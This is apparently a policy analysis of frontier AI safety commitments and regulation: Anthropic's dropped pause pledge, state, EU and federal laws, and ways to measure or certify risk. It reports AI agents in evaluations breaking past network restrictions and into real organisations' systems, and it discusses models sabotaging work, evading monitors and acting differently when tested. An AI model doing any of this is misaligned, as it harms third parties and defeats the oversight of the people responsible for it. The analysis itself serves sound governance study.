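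Outsiders cannot check the basis of the declaration either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing what drives the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster. He may be right, but the public then has to rely on the reviewers, so the choice of reviewer and the terms of access matter more than the length of the report.

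### The case against the change

Williams and Freund were most concerned that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, which they think makes it more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. Keeping it would have been a believable signal that the danger was serious, because pausing would have hurt Anthropic, and it might have pushed governments to act. Reporting a high risk and then justifying going ahead will not have the same effect.

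Other critics care more about the broken promise than about the pause. In 2023 someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that people relied on, and that this makes future trust and coordination harder. Williams and Freund also think the company gave the impression that its promise to pause was binding and failed to correct that impression.

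Hubinger answers that he was describing where the lines were and never said they would not move. The policy always allowed revisions, but a promise that its maker can withdraw whenever keeping it becomes difficult is mostly a statement of present intentions, and employees seem to have presented this one as more than that. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company held to account for having made the promise. Mowshowitz likewise credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance instead of quietly breaking the policy later.

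Outsiders should therefore give less weight to the new goals. The goals Anthropic has met so far are weak evidence of how it will treat one that requires a large sacrifice. It also met its early commitments under the old policy, including the ASL-3 safeguards, but dropped the limit before a threshold forced it to choose between pausing and keeping its competitive position.

Critics also object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, which Williams and Freund describe as the company grading its own homework. This was largely true before 2026 too, because Anthropic decided which thresholds its models had crossed. But a wrong judgement then would have violated a limit, and there are now fewer limits to break. As in Coglianese and Lazer's model, a rule that mainly requires planning tends to produce plans, and the company adopts costly safeguards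 only if it wants to.

The change may also weaken other companies' promises. Many modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund fear that some will drop their own commitments to pause without adding reports or roadmaps. Mowshowitz expects the change to make others less willing to make sacrifices for safety, and to encourage those who want to go ahead regardless. None of them offers evidence that version 3 has led any company to weaken its promises.

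### Williams and Freund's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. In their view, the company could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option. Using the clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They also value the Risk Reports, particularly for covering models that the company uses only internally, which can be dangerous before release.

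The change does not remove the temptation to understate one's own contribution. Anthropic can still justify a decision by comparing its models with other developers', and the main new check is approval by its own board and the Trust.

Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for others. They suggest a minimum level of staffing or investment for the Roadmap's goals, and board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. The first is an input commitment and the second a process commitment, so Anthropic controls whether it meets them, and neither would require it to stop.

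In one week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The company calls this a conservative estimate and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on computers. A starting floor of 6% would have required no change that week, but it would keep the share from shrinking if competition intensified. Like OpenAI's 20% pledge, it would need a fixed definition of safety work and an outsider who can see the accounts.

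### Whether competitors justify dropping a limit on one's own risk

One of the two claims in Anthropic's argument is that it does not control the total risk. This is true, but the old policy limited only the risk from Anthropic's own models, and the company could always keep within that limit by not training or deploying them. An agency with a target for road deaths has no such option. The main obstacle to keeping the limit was what Anthropic would have to give up to do so, rather than a lack of control.

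The other claim is that a pause by a careful developer could raise the total risk. If so, a limit that forces a pause would be harmful even though the company could keep to it. Whether the claim holds depends on how dangerous the company's own models are. In the earlier example, five developers each create a 1% chance of catastrophe a year. If one stops, the total risk rises only if the average risk from the other four goes above about 1.25%. That threshold would be about 1.03% if the developer that stopped had created a risk of only 0.1%, and about 1.75% if it had created a risk of 3%.

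So the argument is most convincing for a developer whose own risk is very low, but a limit would require a pause only from a developer whose models have become too dangerous by its own standard. Stopping does the most good in that case, and the risk from other developers would have to rise a lot to offset it. That risk might rise that much, because a rival could gain the careful company's customers and staff, and the world could lose the company's safety research. Nobody has estimated these effects well enough to say how often they would outweigh the benefit.

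The case for dropping the limit also depends on the kind of risk. If a competitor already offers an equally capable model with weak safeguards, withdrawing Anthropic's model prevents little harm, because someone who wants help with a weapon can use the competitor's. The same is partly true of theft, since a thief can go to the developer with the weakest defences. The case is weakest for sabotage of the company's work by a model inside Anthropic, because this happens on computers that Anthropic controls, and a competitor's carelessness does not make it less likely or less harmful. Anthropic expects to be able to show that its models will not carry out catastrophic sabotage, but it has not promised to stop if it can't.

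A narrower change would have met most of the company's objections. Anthropic could have moved protection against the most capable states to the industry recommendations, kept a limit on dangers inside the company, and retained an exception for cases where a pause would clearly increase the total risk. An outsider would have had to decide when the exception applied, because a company under competitive pressure will nearly always find that it does. Anthropic accepts much of this reasoning for the industry as a whole. In its policy, it recommends that third parties determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

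## What AI laws ask of developers, and the case for asking for results

Since January 2026, a California law called SB 53 has required Anthropic and its largest rivals to publish safety frameworks. The European Union's AI Act already imposed similar duties, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. All three laws determine which models they cover by an input, the computing power used in training. Most of the duties concern process, but companies must also report incidents, which are outcomes.

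| Law | Which developers it covers | Main duties | Incidents to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Those whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train | "Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", test models, keep them secure | Serious incidents, "without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | Those whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations; the framework duty applies only above $500 million in yearly revenue | "Write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
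| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | Safety incidents, within 72 hours |

An operation is a single arithmetic step. Lawmakers count operations because a company knows the rough total before it starts training, and so before the model can harm anyone. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a company with 10,000 such chips passes the EU's threshold after about 29 days of training and California's after about 290.

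The count is a poor guide to danger, though. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year. After two years, a company could match today's 10²⁶ model with about 10²⁵ operations, and California's law would not cover the new model. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call such thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested. They want lawmakers to be able to replace the measure as well as update the number. The EU has some of that flexibility, because the European Commission can designate a model below the EU's threshold as a systemic risk.

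### Promises that become binding

The EU's code of practice describes how a developer can meet the Act's duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework, assess risks throughout a model's life, and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. The last promise limits an outcome, but each company sets its own criteria for "acceptable", as under the Seoul commitments.

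Because California's law requires a company to "comply with" its own published framework, a company that ignores its framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, whereas breaking a voluntary promise usually brings only bad publicity. But the law lets the company decide most of what the framework says. A developer that promises to pause at a specific threshold takes on a legal risk that it could avoid by saying it "may consider" pausing, so the law also gives companies a reason to be vague.

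The New York legislature's original bill would have gone further by banning a large developer from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", which is a limit on results. The amendments that brought the act close to California's removed that ban and kept the duties to plan, publish and report.

### Incident reports depend on someone looking

All three laws treat an incident mainly as information for the government. This avoids punishing a careful developer for bad luck, but it works only if developers notice incidents and the law counts them as such.

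Both conditions can fail. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, recount how AI agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got past network restrictions between May and July 2026 and compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, and a deadline of 15 days from discovery does little to shorten such a delay.

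After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and eventually found four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. If each incident took up one transcript, about one transcript in 35,000 contained an incident, and someone who read 1,000 at random would have had less than a 3% chance of finding any. So the number of incidents a company finds depends partly on how hard it looks.

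California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if someone dies or is hurt. It can also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The EU's code is broader and asks signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days. The broader definition is more useful for rare disasters, since regulators learn most from failures that happen often enough to be counted.

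### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

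| Bill | What it asks of developers | Who checks | Kind of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Mostly process |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before releasing an advanced model | Independent verification organisations | Depends on what the regulator requires for approval |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Meeting government safety standards; paying for harm from models' unintended actions | Government evaluators inside the companies | All kinds |

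The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed public history. It grew out of a June draft described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft covered companies that developed the most powerful models and had more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Licensed auditors would have checked every six months whether a company was following its own safety plan. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers saw the influence of the California, New York and Illinois laws in the draft. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) lists the duties in the version introduced in July: publish information about models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. Nearly all of these are process duties, and incidents again serve as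 information.

The SAFE AI Act draft is unusual because it would use every kind of target. The government could limit "inputs to the development of frontier models" or how fast a model's capabilities grow, which is closer to an outcome. It could also require a level of human oversight, which is a process. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so they would pay based on results. If such liability had applied in July 2026, Hugging Face could have claimed its losses without first finding the missing step in OpenAI's safety plan. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, but the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

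Even bills that mostly regulate process let the government act on predicted harm. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development work over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill is stricter about when the government may act. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and could do so only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that companies could pay their evaluators directly, provided the pay did not depend on the findings. That condition removes the most direct incentive to be lenient,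 but evaluators might still be lenient in order to be hired again.

These definitions set a numerical threshold for how severe the harm must be, but not for how likely. A model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 5,000 people causes five deaths on average. Judges could disagree about whether that is a "foreseeable" risk of killing more than 50, so one might halt a model that another would allow, even if both accepted the same evidence.

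### Why fixed rules fit AI badly

The main argument for regulating process is that AI is so varied. Coglianese and Crum argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that a regulator can prescribe a design or a test only for a fairly stable class of products whose problems have well-understood causes. AI systems differ in purpose, design and training, and developers keep changing them. A ban on using race as a variable, for example, may not stop discrimination, because a model can infer race from postcodes. Coglianese, who had earlier worked out with Lazer when each type of rule suits an industry, therefore considers AI suited to management-based rules.

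The variety of uses also counts against rules about results. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives the example of a restaurant that uses a general-purpose model to take orders. A test of how accurately it relays orders might be enough. If the restaurant then lets the model answer questions about allergens, a mistake could kill someone, and the original test would not cover it. The regulator would need to foresee each such use and find a way to monitor it. The firm is usually better placed to do both, so Coglianese and Crum would require it to look for risks continually, test for them, document what it does and open the records to outsiders. The EU AI Act similarly requires risk management for high-risk uses of AI to be a "continuous iterative process".

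Coglianese and Crum want other requirements alongside process rules. For example, a law could require chatbots to direct suicidal users to a crisis line, or require an AI braking system to pass the same performance test as any other brake. They would make the duties stricter for models that can do more harm or have caused trouble before, up to requiring a regulator to approve the firm's plan.

One of Coglianese and Crum's examples arguably supports asking for results. In 2018 a self-driving test car in Arizona killed a woman crossing the street at night. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to identify her. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more night-time testing, but a required test of whether the car stops for pedestrians in the dark would have been more likely to reveal the problem.

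Their evidence that management-based rules work comes from toxic chemicals and food, where the gains were real but modest and, for chemicals, seemed to fade after about six years. The argument from variety is also weaker for catastrophes than for AI in general. Anthropic's draft names only three sources of catastrophe (biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control), and only a few companies make the models concerned. The ways a model might contribute to these harms do change quickly, which is a reason to avoid prescribing safeguards but not, by itself, a reason to avoid setting a limit on the harm, if someone can measure the risk.

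### Duties that miss the people who know

Process duties also assume that whoever has the duty can foresee and control the risks. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that autonomous agents undermine both assumptions. An agent decides how to pursue the goal its user sets, and it may recruit other agents. Suppose a bank uses an agent to handle complaints. The model's developer knows some of the model's weaknesses but not how the bank will use it. The company that adapted the model for banking may have added new weaknesses, and some may appear only when all the parts run together.

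Rules that put the whole duty on the bank are then too broad, since they make it answer for risks it could not have known about, and too narrow, since they miss the developer and the adapter, who could have prevented some of those risks. Reed and colleagues would keep the bank mainly responsible but also give the others duties according to what each contributed, knew and could control. This applies the controllability principle to a supply chain. The frontier laws fit this approach better than the bank's rules do because they already put their duties on developers, but a developer may also fail to foresee what its agents will do.

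Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that reasonable decisions sometimes turn out badly. They want a named person to own each consequential decision, such as releasing a model or classing an incident as minor, and a record made before anyone acts on it. A serious harm or a sign that the process has failed would trigger a public review, which "judges the decision, not the outcome". The reviewers would ask whether the company disclosed its evidence, stated its uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and left its critics alone. Judging the outcome instead would encourage people to act like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients.

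This resembles Holmström's arrangement in which a bad result leads to an investigation and not directly to a penalty. It improves on an ordinary safety plan because the record shows what the company knew at the time, so nobody can rewrite the reasons afterwards. The standard is weak, however, because a company could pass by answering every warning in writing, even if it gave a poor reason each time. Reviewers therefore need to judge whether the reasons were good, which takes nearly as much expertise as making the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to publish how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. If that number is always zero, the company should be expected to explain why.

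### Governments set the results, private regulators find the means

A government might know what result it wants but lack the engineers to achieve it. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose that the government set required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that can show their methods achieve those outcomes. Each car company would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which one and switch later.

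A private regulator might write rules and carry out inspections, as governments do. It might also collect data from every car and use machine learning to spot dangerous driving before it causes a crash. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to encourage investment in inventions like this, which they think public agencies are unlikely to produce. Elected governments would make the choices about values, such as how many accidents to tolerate. At present, governments leave many such choices to industry standards bodies, whose standards are hard to access. The 14 AI standards that Hadfield and Clark bought cost about $2,500, and the licence forbade sharing them.

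In their scheme, private regulators compete on cost and convenience but not on safety, because any regulator that misses the government's outcome targets loses its licence. The scheme therefore depends on the government noticing when a regulator misses them. With cars, it could do so within a year. If one regulator's clients drive 100 million miles a year and the permitted rate is one injury crash per million miles, the government would expect about 100 crashes, give or take 10, so 150 would stand out.

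Even careless AI developers would probably go years without a catastrophe, so the absence of one would not show whether their regulator was strict or lax. If developers could choose their regulator, a lax one would win customers during those years because it would be cheaper and more pleasant to deal with, and competition between regulators would make safety worse.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a market with only two or three developers may be too small for several regulators, and they cite two warnings. Credit rating agencies, which the law shielded from liability and the government hardly supervised, failed in the 2008 financial crisis. Oversight by America's aviation regulator was underfunded and inadequate before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. Both had ties to the industry, Clark as a founder of Anthropic and Hadfield as an adviser to OpenAI.

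The independent verification organisations in the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills look like private regulators, but the kind of market Hadfield and Clark describe would also need a measured outcome that the government could use as grounds for revoking a regulator's licence.

### Certifying a failure rate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) tries to supply the missing measurement. It objects that AI laws demand acceptable risk without saying how much risk is acceptable or how to check it. The paper follows the example of civil aviation, which requires that a critical function such as flight control fail no more than once in a billion hours.

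Levy and Perl's procedure has two stages. In the first, a public authority chooses δ, the highest failure rate it will accept, and ε, the range of conditions in which the system must stay below that rate. Choosing δ means deciding how much harm to accept, as setting a speed limit does, and engineers can't derive it from the technology. Levy and Perl want the authority to make this choice openly, before anyone tests the system.

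Then testers sample the system's behaviour. In the example of an automatic brake, they:

1. take a picture in which the system correctly sees a pedestrian, and make many slightly altered copies with glare, scratches on the lens or sensor noise
2. record how much confidence the system gives to the best wrong answer for each copy
3. fit a bell curve to those scores and calculate from it how often the wrong answer would cross a set confidence limit
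4. repeat this for a random sample of pictures, average the results and add a margin for sampling error

If the average plus the margin is no more than δ, the system passes. The testers need no access to the system's internals, and anyone can repeat the test. After an update, the system must pass again. The authority can also divide δ among conditions according to how common they are. Suppose the authority allows one failure per million pictures. Glare affects 5% of pictures and causes 10 failures per million of those, while scratches affect 1% and cause 20 per million of those. Sensor noise affects every picture and causes 0.2 failures per million. The total is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2, or 0.9 per million, so the system passes.

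This is a real target for results, set before any harm occurs. But Levy and Perl present the brake as a proof of concept and did not certify an actual one, and very low failure rates are hard to establish. The margin in the last step comes from Hoeffding's inequality, under which the number of samples needed is

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

where t is the margin and α the accepted chance of being wrong. For a δ of one in a billion and 99% confidence, t can be at most 10⁻⁹, so n is at least 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At a million samples a second, that would take about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl say that developers can calculate the number in advance, but do not give it. They do warn that Hoeffding's bounds are very conservative. A simple pass-or-fail test would need far fewer samples, about 4.6 billion without a single failure. That may be feasible for pictures, but not for AI agents whose tasks take hours.

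With the bell curve, testers need fewer samples for each picture because they can estimate the rate of a rare failure without seeing one. But the estimate depends on the far end of the curve, where they have no data. A one-in-a-billion failure lies six standard deviations from the mean. If the true spread were 10% wider than the fitted curve's, the failure rate would be about 25 times as high.

Language models are harder still. When testers add random typing errors to a prompt, the scores often do not follow a bell curve, and then the formal guarantee does not hold. In one check, the estimate was only 0.17 percentage points from the true figure. That is excellent for most purposes, but the error is 1.7 million times the aviation limit. Levy and Perl also exclude deliberate attacks and situations outside the tested range, which cover most of the ways people fear a frontier model could cause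 a catastrophe.

To cover those, a certificate would need a sample of conditions that included determined attackers and unfamiliar situations. Testers would need a failure they could observe safely, such as an attempt to disable monitoring, and some knowledge of how often it would lead to disaster. The model would also have to behave the same way in tests as in real use. Even then, the certificate would require a very large number of tests. Suppose agents perform a billion tasks a year and the public accepts one catastrophe per thousand years. That allows one catastrophe per trillion tasks. Showing with 95% confidence that a model meets this limit would take about three trillion tasks without a failure, or 3,000 years of normal use.

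Testing each safeguard separately would reduce the number of tests needed, as it does for nuclear reactors. About 30,000 tests with no sabotage attempt can show that a model attempts sabotage in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, and 300 more with no missed attempt can show that a monitor misses fewer than 1 attempt in 100. If the two failures are independent, these results suggest that undetected sabotage occurs in fewer than 1 in a million tasks, which would take three million tests to show directly. But a capable model might attempt sabotage mainly when the monitor is likely to miss it, and multiplying the two rates would then give far too low a figure.

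### Making developers pay for results

Liability rules avoid the measuring problem because they apply after harm has occurred. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, has drafted a state law that would let plaintiffs hold frontier developers liable for catastrophic harm their models cause "without proving negligence, defect, or absence of human control". In its summary of the bill, the institute (2026) argues that this would give developers a powerful reason to make models safe before release. The Institute for Law & AI made a similar case about SB 1047, an earlier California bill, arguing that developers should focus on making their systems safe rather than on preventing the state's lawyers from proving a flaw in their safety plan.

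That is a good answer to paper compliance, and it should work well for harms that a large developer can pay for and that happen often enough to affect its budget, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. It works less well for the catastrophes the model bill is about, because a company has little reason to fear damages beyond what it owns. Victims would also have to trace the harm to one company's model. The SAFE AI Act draft covers unintended actions against third parties, so it also applies to the smaller, more frequent harms.

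### Whether anyone can measure the risk before harm

Supporters of process rules and supporters of outcome targets mostly agree that regulators can't prescribe how to build a safe model. They disagree about whether anyone can measure how dangerous a model is before it hurts people. Coglianese and Crum think the harmful outputs of general-purpose models are often too numerous, too hard to define or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor. Levy and Perl think measurement is possible for many systems and the lack of a public standard is a political failure.

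For today's frontier models, the doubters have the stronger argument. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules and found that its main requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that "do not yet exist". Bommasani and colleagues likewise describe the science of evaluating AI as immature.

But this also counts against process rules. A company cannot plan sensibly against a risk it has no way to estimate, and an auditor can confirm that the company ran an evaluation without knowing whether the evaluation detects anything. All three federal bills include a power to block a model, which requires someone to decide that the risk is too high. Without a way to measure the risk, officials will have to rely on judgement, and they will probably block a model only after a visible incident, if at all.

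Regulators could settle part of the dispute by asking developers to predict how often common failures will occur. Anthropic, for example, might have used its search of old transcripts to predict one break-in per 35,000 evaluation runs, or about 28 in the next million if nothing changed. A count of 60 would show within months that the estimate was wrong or that the models had become worse. If a developer's predictions kept coming true, regulators would have reason to place some trust in its figures for similar failures. Its estimate for a catastrophe would still depend on how often a small failure turns into a large one, which regulators can't learn by counting small failures.
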